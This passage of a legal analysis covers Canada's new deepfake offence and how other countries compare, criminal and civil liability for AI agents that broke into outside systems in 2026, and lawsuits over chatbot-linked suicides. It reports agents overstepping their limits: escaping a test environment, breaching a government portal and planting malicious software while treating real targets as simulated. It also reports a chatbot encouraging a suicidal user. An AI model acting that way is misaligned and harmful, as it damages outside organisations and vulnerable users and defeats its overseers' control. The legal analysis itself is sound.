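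Making a realistic sexual fake of a 17-year-old was a serious crime even if the maker never sent it to anyone, but Parliament's offence for non-consensual images did not cover making one of an 18-year-old and posting it online.

### What Bill C-16 changed

The government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025, a few weeks after reports of the Burlington acquittal. In committee, the justice minister described such rulings as a rare case of judges openly identifying a need for new legislation, according to openparliament.ca. Most of the law took effect on 18 July 2026, a month after royal assent, according to the Department of Justice Canada.

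The new definition keeps the old one for real recordings and adds a separate paragraph for fakes. Under that paragraph an intimate image includes a visual representation that meets these conditions:

- Someone made it by electronic or mechanical means, which include AI software.
- It shows an identifiable person.
- It depicts the person as nude, as nearly nude, as exposing sexual organs or as engaged in explicit sexual activity.
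- It is likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person.

Canada's new paragraph on explicit deepfakes borrows "representation" from the child abuse offence and leaves out the privacy conditions. David Fraser explains in his blog post *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (privacylawyer.ca, 2026) that those conditions would make no sense for an invented picture, because the person shown was not present at any recording. The Halifax images would satisfy all four conditions of the new paragraph. But criminal law is not retroactive, so anyone who sent a fake before 18 July 2026 can be tried only under the old wording.

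Parliament also doubled the maximum sentence to ten years and created an offence of threatening to distribute an intimate image, real or fake. A man who threatens to post a fake of his ex-wife now commits a crime even if he demands nothing, as long as he means to intimidate her or to be taken seriously.

People who wanted a wider law have criticized the condition about mistaking the picture for a recording. The Canadian Bar Association warned that it could exclude a realistic body in an unrealistic scene, such as a sex act with an imaginary animal, according to National Post's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026). Dunn had raised the same worry in 2024 with the example of a sexual deepfake set in outer space, where nobody would believe the scene but the woman's face and body could look entirely real. It is also unclear how judges will treat the many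 deepfakes that their makers openly label as fake. The label may prevent a mistake about the video as a whole, but the wording refers to "the depiction", which a viewer could still mistake for a recording if someone copied it without the label. Dunn cites an American survey by Kugler and Pace in which participants thought distributing sexual deepfakes was highly blameworthy even with a clear label.

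### The Grok images and "nearly nude"

The bill's first draft would probably have missed a wave of images that appeared while Parliament was considering it. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform, to edit photographs of women and sometimes children without their consent. BetaKit's *Grok’s non-consensual sexual images highlight gaps in Canada’s deepfake laws* describes requests for bikinis made of dental floss or printed with swastikas. Musk said users, not xAI, would be legally responsible for illegal images.

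Undressing apps had existed for years, but Grok produced the edits inside a social network, where people saw them without looking for them. X later restricted the feature to paying users. Canada's AI minister pointed to Bill C-16 as the remedy. Dunn replied that the bill "would not actually address the majority" of the images of adults, according to CFJC Today's *Federal bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes wouldn’t cover X images* (2026). The bill's original text covered only nudity, exposed sexual organs and explicit sexual activity, so it did not cover an image of a woman in a transparent bikini.

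In the spring, the Commons justice committee adopted an amendment by the Conservative MP Andrew Lawton that added "nearly nude" and the reference to AI software. Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that the Bloc Québécois MP Rhéal Fortin objected that the phrase was not defined precisely enough. Members rejected a broader proposal from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party, which would have covered sexualised or humiliating images, such as those of women in see-through swimwear or covered in bruises.

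Fortin's objection matters because people need fair notice of whether "nearly nude" includes an ordinary bikini, underwear or a soaked T-shirt. Civil statutes in British Columbia and Prince Edward Island already used the phrase, but vague wording does less harm in a lawsuit than in an offence that carries ten years in prison. Because courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused, the offence may still not cover borderline images.

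The offence is also vaguer for fakes than for photographs. A real picture of someone on a crowded beach usually falls outside it, however little they were wearing, because they had no expectation of privacy. The paragraph on fakes has no such requirement, so a realistic AI picture of a cabinet minister in tiny swimming trunks might be an intimate image, even if its maker meant it as a joke about his policies. Fraser thought even the original bill was open to a constitutional challenge because the Code's defence for acts that serve the public good might not protect political satire. The Department of Justice Canada review listed freedom of expression among the rights the bill might affect. No court has yet ruled on the point.

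English law avoids much of this uncertainty by describing the borderline cases. Its definition of an intimate state includes buttocks or breasts visible through wet or transparent clothing, or covered only by underwear. A prosecutor could apply that test to most of the Grok edits without asking a judge to decide how close to nude an image must be.

### Making an image and keeping it

The law that Parliament passed does not criminalise creating deepfakes, although some MPs told the House that the bill would. The text that Department of Justice Canada publishes keeps the old list of forbidden acts, all of which involve passing the image on or offering it to others. A man who makes fake nudes of his colleagues and keeps them on his laptop commits no offence under section 162.1, and the threat offence does not apply until he threatens someone.

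The National Association of Women and the Law (NAWL, 2026) asked Parliament to close this gap. Part of the case is practical, since nobody can leak or threaten to share an image that does not exist. Dunn argues on principle that a synthetic image, unlike a fantasy, exists outside its maker's head and takes control of a woman's sexual identity away from her. On this view, making the image is already a wrong, and sharing it is a further wrong.

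Others object to the comparison with physical abuse or to the use of criminal law. Dunn discusses the philosopher Carl Öhman's argument that making a single sexual deepfake for oneself is close to fantasising, although the practice as a whole may still be wrong. Two British studies she cites found that people judged deepfakes more harmful when the maker shared them than when he kept them private. A Carleton University commentary adds that harassment and extortion laws already cover those uses of the images, and that criminal punishment has often served victims of sexual violence badly. Police would also rarely learn of a private image without searching someone's devices. This last objection is less persuasive because they sometimes find such images while investigating other things, as they did with the youth pastor's collection.

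The criminal liability of a company that runs an undressing app is less certain. Canada has no offence of supplying such a tool for use on adults. A prosecutor might argue that the company "transmits" or "makes available" an intimate image when it returns the finished picture to the customer, and that a company that advertises undressing strangers is at least reckless about consent. No Canadian court has ruled on these arguments. A separate bill, C-34, deals with platforms' duty to take images down.

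### Where other countries draw the line

**United Kingdom.** The UK has moved furthest, although its first law was narrower than Canada's. The offence that Parliament created for England and Wales in 2015 expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced it with offences of sharing, or threatening to share, an image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. The words "or appears to show" deal with the problem that defeated the Halifax prosecution. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, and the government brought that part into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. The government used its Crime and Policing Bill to add an offence for suppliers of nudification tools, software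 that turns pictures of clothed people into fake nudes.

**European Union.** Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets minimum rules that member states must write into their criminal law by June 2027. States must punish people who make intimate material accessible to the public without consent, where serious harm is likely. For fakes, the directive refers to images that make it appear that someone is engaged in sexually explicit activities, which poorly describes a picture of a woman standing naked. Threats count only if they are meant to coerce the victim into doing or not doing something, and creating a fake counts only if the maker then publishes it.

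The AI Act covers the tools instead. It has a new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, which lawmakers meant to cover both purpose-built undressing apps and general systems released without reasonable safeguards. The ban does not apply to private individuals who use these systems, because the Act exempts personal use.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A reasonable person must find the forgery indistinguishable from an authentic picture, a test similar to Canada's. If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it, or the company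 that supplied the software. Some states cover these cases. Texas punishes producing a sexual deepfake without consent as well as distributing one, and a 2025 amendment lets victims sue the owners of nudification apps.

| | Making | Sharing | Threatening to share | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No offence if the image shows an adult | Offence, up to 10 years | Offence, even without a demand | No specific offence |
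| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Offence, as is asking someone to make one | Offence | Offence | Offence added through the Crime and Policing Bill |
| European Union | Only if the maker then publishes it | Offence required by June 2027 if public and likely to cause serious harm | Offence required if the threat is meant to coerce | Banned under the AI Act |
| United States | No federal offence; offence in Texas | Federal offence; also in Texas | Federal offence; also in Texas | No federal offence; civil claims in Texas |

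The outcome of the Halifax case would differ under each of these laws. In England the man would have committed an offence as soon as he made the first picture, and Canadian law would now apply when he sent it. The federal American act would require proof that he intended or caused harm, which should not be hard given that he sent one woman fakes of herself. The EU's minimum rules might not cover him, because he sent the pictures privately to a few individuals and the directive concerns material made accessible to the public. Member states can go further, so the outcome in each will depend on how its parliament writes the offence.

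## Harm done by an AI agent that nobody intended

The men in Burlington and Halifax chose to send the fake nudes, but the charges against them failed because their actions did not fit the wording of the offence. AI agents raise the opposite problem. An agent's actions may fit the wording of an offence exactly, even though nobody told it to take them or knew about them until later. Most serious offences require a person or company with a guilty state of mind, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person or a company.

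Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind because a conviction can mean prison and lasting disgrace, which most people think fair only for someone who chose to do wrong. A witness commits perjury, for example, only by making a statement they know is false or do not believe. A witness who misremembers commits no crime, however much damage the evidence does. Legislatures create some offences that need no guilty mind, but mostly for regulatory matters such as selling unsafe food, where the usual penalty is a fine.

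### What unauthorised access requires

Computer intrusion shows the difficulty well. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person can go to prison for up to two years if four things are true:

- The person caused access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system, or caused a change to it.
- The access or change was unauthorised.
- The person intended to cause it.
- The person knew that it was unauthorised.

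The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly punishes intentional access without authorisation. Some of the more serious offences in these statutes require only recklessness about the resulting damage, but the person must still have deliberately acted without permission.

A hacker who orders an agent to break into a bank's computers satisfies every element of the crime, because the agent is a tool like any other program. The law is harder to apply when an agent given a harmless task breaks into a system while carrying it out.

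### The intrusions of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. PBS reported that in July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was meant to have no internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the solution to their test.

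In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic did not find the earliest case, from January, until August.

The Medicare case probably satisfies the first two elements of the Australian offence, although a defence lawyer might argue that the portal did not restrict its files because it responded without a password. The elements about state of mind are much harder to prove. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent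 is not a legal person, so a prosecutor must prove that the person or company that deployed it had the required intention and knowledge. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

Treating the models as people would not settle the matter either. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. A human tester who honestly made that mistake would not have known that the access was unauthorised. In a worse case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it planted malicious software on a public repository and used a victim's credentials to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved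 much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a model's willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, whether or not any employee was reckless in the legal sense.

After the Medicare breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but did not publish the review. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A journalist asked Albanese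 whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, and he did not directly answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The reason remains unknown, and no court has applied the offence to these facts.

Anthropic notified the organisations affected in its four cases and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR can find out what happened, but it has no power to punish anyone or award compensation.

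### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before anyone sold AI agents. Set out step by step, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of what would bring it about, and enough control over it.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, because the machine does what its designers built it to do.
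3. A machine that learns acts on patterns it has picked up from experience, which its maker did not write and cannot fully predict. Its operator cannot predict them either.
4. When learned behaviour causes harm, then, neither the maker nor the operator had the required knowledge and control.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias did not think it realistic for society to give up such machines, so he expected it to face the gap.

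In *Responsibility gap or responsibility shift?*, the legal scholar Monika Simmler responds to this kind of argument by contending that responsibility moves to other people instead of vanishing. The argument she disputes is weakest at step 4, which treats control over a particular act as the only control that counts. A dog's owner cannot predict which visitor the dog will bite, but can decide whether to keep it on a lead. Similarly, the people who release an unpredictable system choose where it runs and what it can reach. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that preventing such hacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

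Simmler's reply is convincing about blame in general but less useful to a prosecutor, because an engineer's failure to isolate a test is a different act from breaking into a company. Criminal law may have no offence for that careless act, or may treat it as far less serious than the harm that followed.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, says that autonomous systems may create "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable, but do not necessarily do so. It also notes that plenty of harm done by humans leads to no liability, so whether a particular gap is unacceptable depends on what civil or criminal liability is for. The paper makes no proposals, but it raises the radical option of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, while accepting that current systems may not be advanced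 enough to warrant it. Legal personality would let victims sue the agent itself, but they would gain little unless it also had money or insurance.

### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Lawyers have several ways to connect an AI agent's acts to a human, though each has limits. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* therefore goes too far when it says in its headline that the law "has no idea who to blame".

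Recklessness is the most promising basis for prosecution where the offence accepts it. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products sell better, and nobody checks the messages. In the UK, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to invest. The company did not know about any particular falsehood, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that it was aware of the risk that the system would send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. A company that had tested the system thoroughly and believed false statements were very unlikely could have a good defence.

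That defence should get weaker as incidents accumulate. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, and it has now published a detailed account of the serious ones. A laboratory that connected a similar model to the internet next year without controls could hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger. Courts in many countries also treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, so a manager who stopped reading an agent's messages after the first complaint would struggle to claim ignorance. But the basic offence of computer intrusion requires intent and knowledge, and ordinary recklessness about what an agent might do is not enough to establish either.

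### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use someone else to commit a crime. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a small child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder because the child was the innocent agent through whom she killed.

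The doctrine attributes the act to the person behind it, but only if that person already has the guilty mind. It would cover a man who used an AI agent to empty his neighbour's bank account, though a prosecutor could more simply describe the agent as his tool. Describing it that way may be safer in Australia, where the equivalent federal rule refers to procuring the conduct of "another person". The doctrine does not help when an agent strays from a harmless task, because the person behind it has no guilty mind.

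### Attributing a crime to a company

A company has no mind of its own, so the law borrows one from the people who run it. Canada's Criminal Code does this in two ways. Section 22.2 applies to offences that require intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company is a party to such an offence if a senior officer, acting at least partly to benefit it, does one of three things:

- takes part in the offence while acting within the scope of their authority
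- has the required state of mind and directs other representatives to do the forbidden act
- knows that a representative is committing or about to commit the offence, and does not take all reasonable measures to stop it.

The Code defines a representative as a director, partner, employee, member, agent or contractor. "Agent" here means someone with legal authority to act for the company, so it almost certainly does not include software. A senior officer who learned that an AI agent was attacking a rival and let it continue might still be guilty as a participant in the crime, but not for failing in the duty to stop a representative.

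Section 22.1 covers offences of negligence and is better suited to failures spread across an organisation. A court can combine the conduct of several representatives, even when no one's conduct would be enough alone, provided the responsible senior officers also departed markedly from the care expected of them. Suppose three hospital employees each skip a check on an agent that orders supplies, the agent cancels the oxygen, and a patient dies. The hospital could be guilty of criminal negligence causing death if the combined failures were serious enough. But criminal negligence requires death or bodily harm, so it does not cover stolen data.

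British law once required prosecutors to find a "directing mind", usually someone near the top of the company. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The government wrote its Crime and Policing Bill to extend this rule to all offences. The change makes it harder for a large company to avoid liability because of its complexity, but a human manager must still have committed the offence.

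Australia is considering a way round that requirement. The rapid review recommended that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Britain already punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery or fraud, but only when a person associated with the company commits the underlying crime. The Australian offence, as the recommendation describes it, would need no human offender.

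The idea addresses the gap directly, but the difficult drafting remains to be done. "Harmful conduct" is too vague for a criminal statute, which must give fair notice, and an offence aimed at developers might miss a business that gives a safe model dangerous permissions. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it will also create a safety regulator. Any new offence would come too late to apply to the June breach.

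### Negligence and vicarious liability

Negligence does not require intent, but it raises other problems, which the Law Commission illustrates with the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers designed the robot to recognise and avoid people, and it had never hurt anyone in a very large number of tests. Nobody can work out why it injured the infant.

The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. This argument would probably fail, because negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. It is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might somehow hurt a child, even if the chance is tiny. The Commission wonders whether this makes all harm from such systems foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution, because they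 then did not breach their duty of care and the family's negligence claim fails. A claim for a defective product, however, does not depend on carelessness.

Long supply chains make it harder to know whom to sue. In another of the Commission's examples, a hospital uses an AI diagnostic system that one company built on a second company's model, with data that a third company prepared. The hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the system as instructed. The data company may have caused the error, but no settled rule establishes that a company so far removed from the patient owes them a duty. The House of Lords dealt with this kind of distance in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), when it allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that she said contained a snail, although a café had sold it.

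A negligence claim over the 2026 intrusions looks more promising than any criminal charge. The companies controlled the tests, and internet access was an obvious risk when the models' task was to break into systems. It is less clear what the affected organisations could recover, since their losses were mostly staff time and repairs.

An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, depends on a worker who has committed a tort. Software cannot commit one, even when companies give it work that employees used to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which many American courts follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts have extended vicarious liability to people who are not formally employees, and could perhaps extend it to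 AI agents. That would make cases simpler for claimants, but it would be a larger step than the earlier extensions.

### Autonomy as an excuse

A defendant might try to use the responsibility gap as a defence by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

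Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, but it does not create a new claim. The injured person must still prove every element, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else in the supply chain. The maker of the domestic robot could not blame the robot, but could still claim to have taken reasonable care. The statute does not affect criminal cases, where the obstacle to prosecution is a missing element of the offence rather than a defence.

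### Sorting cases by the type of interaction

AB 316 also leaves open how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes deciding this by how the person and the agent were working together when the harm occurred. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained joint action in terms of plans that fit together. Yao claims only that agents imitate shared planning well enough for users to rely on them, not that AI systems share plans as people do.

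| Type of interaction | Example | Comparison in existing law | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person checks each output of a text editor | Ordinary product defects and warnings | The user, or the maker if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration in which the agent chooses the means | An agent books a costly sponsorship while its user sleeps | Independent contractors | Mainly the developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
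| Collaboration in which the person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot moves a conversation towards self-harm unprompted | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer |

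To classify an agent's harmful step, a court would check the interaction log for four things: whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders. A missing chain suggests drift. If the chain exists but the agent chose a means that nobody had authorised, the case is collaboration.

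The sponsorship example is a real case, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would treat the payment as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and would examine closely whether the software should have asked Heyneman before committing that much money.

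The scheme is useful because it directs courts to things they can check, such as permissions and approvals. However, a hirer usually escapes liability for an independent contractor because the injured person can sue the contractor. When the contractor is software, Yao moves the liability to the developer, and the old doctrine does not itself justify that move. When using the logs, a court would do better to rely on the record of actions than on a model's statements about its beliefs. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

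Under the scheme, the Medicare breach would probably count as collaboration, since looking for health data served the goal of researching medical spending. But OpenAI was both developer and user, so there was little need to divide responsibility. The scheme would be more useful in Anthropic's cases, where an outside partner built the exercises.

### The cases that remain

Harm that an AI agent causes despite reasonable care will often fall outside both criminal law and negligence. If a domestic robot harms an infant even though its makers did everything they should have, the family has to rely on product liability or insurance. The same is true of many accidents that involve no AI, though some people would call it a gap.

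The Medicare breach is a stronger candidate. A company may have been careless and an agent entered a government system, but the criminal offence requires intent and knowledge that apparently nobody had. The government could in theory bring a civil claim, but it would have little to claim beyond the cost of investigating and fixing the portal. Other regulatory duties, such as protecting personal information, may still apply, but OpenAI says the agent obtained no personal information.

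Existing law can also fail to cover harmful text that no human read before it was published. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it blog and respond to people freely, and had not reviewed the post. In the United States, a private person can usually sue for defamation if the publisher was negligent. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted its truth, and an operator who never saw the post would have had no such knowledge or doubts.

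Even when the law supports the victim, someone has to identify the defendant. Anyone can run an open-source agent from a private computer under an invented name, and it may keep sending messages for weeks after its owner stops monitoring it. Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records and told the organisations whose systems their models had entered, but the victim of an anonymous agent may have only a username to give the police.

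## Injuries that tort law does not recognise or cannot trace

Unlike some victims of anonymous AI agents, a chatbot's user almost always has someone to sue, since the company's name is on the app. The company also usually stores the conversations. Chatbot claims tend to fail because the injured person is a stranger to the company, because nobody can show that the conversation caused the injury, or because courts do not award money for that kind of injury.

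The first case to draw wide attention concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her account, which it had to assume was true at that stage. By her account, Sewell felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. He grew withdrawn, quit the basketball team and did worse at school, and he exchanged messages with the character moments before his death.

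### Duty to a stranger

A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually owes its users a duty of care, much as a car maker owes one to drivers. People who never used the chatbot have a weaker claim. Three lawsuits concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and one of the claimants alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

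Courts decide such disputes largely by asking whether harm to someone in the claimant's position was foreseeable. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v JJ* (2018), a Canadian garage left a car unlocked with its keys inside. Two teenagers stole it, and one suffered a severe brain injury when the other crashed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the injured boy no duty of care, because the evidence established that theft was foreseeable but not that the thief would drive dangerously. A chatbot company whose records show users planning violence would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

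Two lawsuits over the same user's conversations with ChatGPT show the problem most clearly. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs in both cases make the same kinds of claim, but only those in the state case have to establish a duty to someone other than the user. Whether a company that noticed the danger had a duty to act is a separate question, and some American states have begun to write such a duty into statute.

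### What reasonable care means for a chatbot

Even when a company owes a duty of care, the claimant needs a standard for judging whether it took enough care. A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but no profession has settled how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Ending the conversation at the first mention of suicide might leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to, but letting it continue for months might be worse.

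Claimants can still find benchmarks for reasonable care. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They argue that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, OpenAI had a cheap precaution available.

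Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. An undefined standard therefore makes a claim expensive and uncertain, but not impossible.

### Product, service or speech

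Strict product liability does not depend on carelessness, so claimants can use it without proving a breach of the standard of care. However, it does not cover services, and American courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It is also hard to apply to words. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product.

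Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* in May 2025, holding that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions" within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

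A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. Garcia complained that the characters stuttered, said "Uhm", displayed dots as if they were typing and insisted that they were real people. These are plausibly features of the design. But she also said that the messages themselves hurt Sewell, and a model's words always depend on how the company trained and configured it. If every harmful sentence counted as a design defect, the exception for ideas would cover nothing, but if none did, a claimant might have to rely only on features such as the typing dots.

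Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud services. Conway held that these allegations were enough, at this stage, for Garcia to sue Google too, as the maker of a component part and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. Judge Conway allowed them to rely on their users' right to receive speech. But they had compared the chatbot to video game characters and social media without explaining why a language model's output is speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage", so they could raise the argument again later.

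In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026), and the terms are secret. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* later reported that the Garcia settlement was not yet final and that the court had extended the deadline for dismissal. No appeals court has reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning, and it does not bind other judges. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI is arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

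### Proof that the conversation caused the act

To prove causation, the claimant has to show both that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

The first part is difficult because few suicides have a single cause. Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, without knowing about Character.AI. A defence lawyer could use that diagnosis to argue that Sewell was already ill. Garcia could answer that the therapist had mistakenly blamed social media for harm caused by Character.AI.

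Transcripts help, but both sides can use them. In *Raine*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis hotlines, trusted people and similar help more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. This supports OpenAI's case that it tried to prevent his death, but it may also mean that the system detected a risk more than 100 times and the conversations continued. In another case, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT on the morning he died that it was time to end his life, and it sent him an affectionate farewell. The message is very damaging evidence about the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, but it does not establish what Shamblin would have done if he had received a different reply.

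Courts long treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation, but many have softened that rule. In the English case *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), an automated arm in a factory badly injured a worker, who became severely depressed and killed himself six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the accident had caused the depression that drove him to it. A family that can prove a chatbot caused a relative's mental illness could make a similar argument.

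In March 2026 a California jury traced psychological harm to software, finding Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict concerned social media, but the evidence about design and vulnerability is similar for chatbots.

The Raine case has not reached that point. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge took over. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations ranging from help with self-harm to the reinforcement of delusions. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.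 One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation behind them.

### Distress, dependence and isolation

To succeed in a tort claim, someone who becomes lonely, obsessed or miserable through using a chatbot, without becoming ill, has to show that this counts as damage. Countries set the threshold for damage differently.

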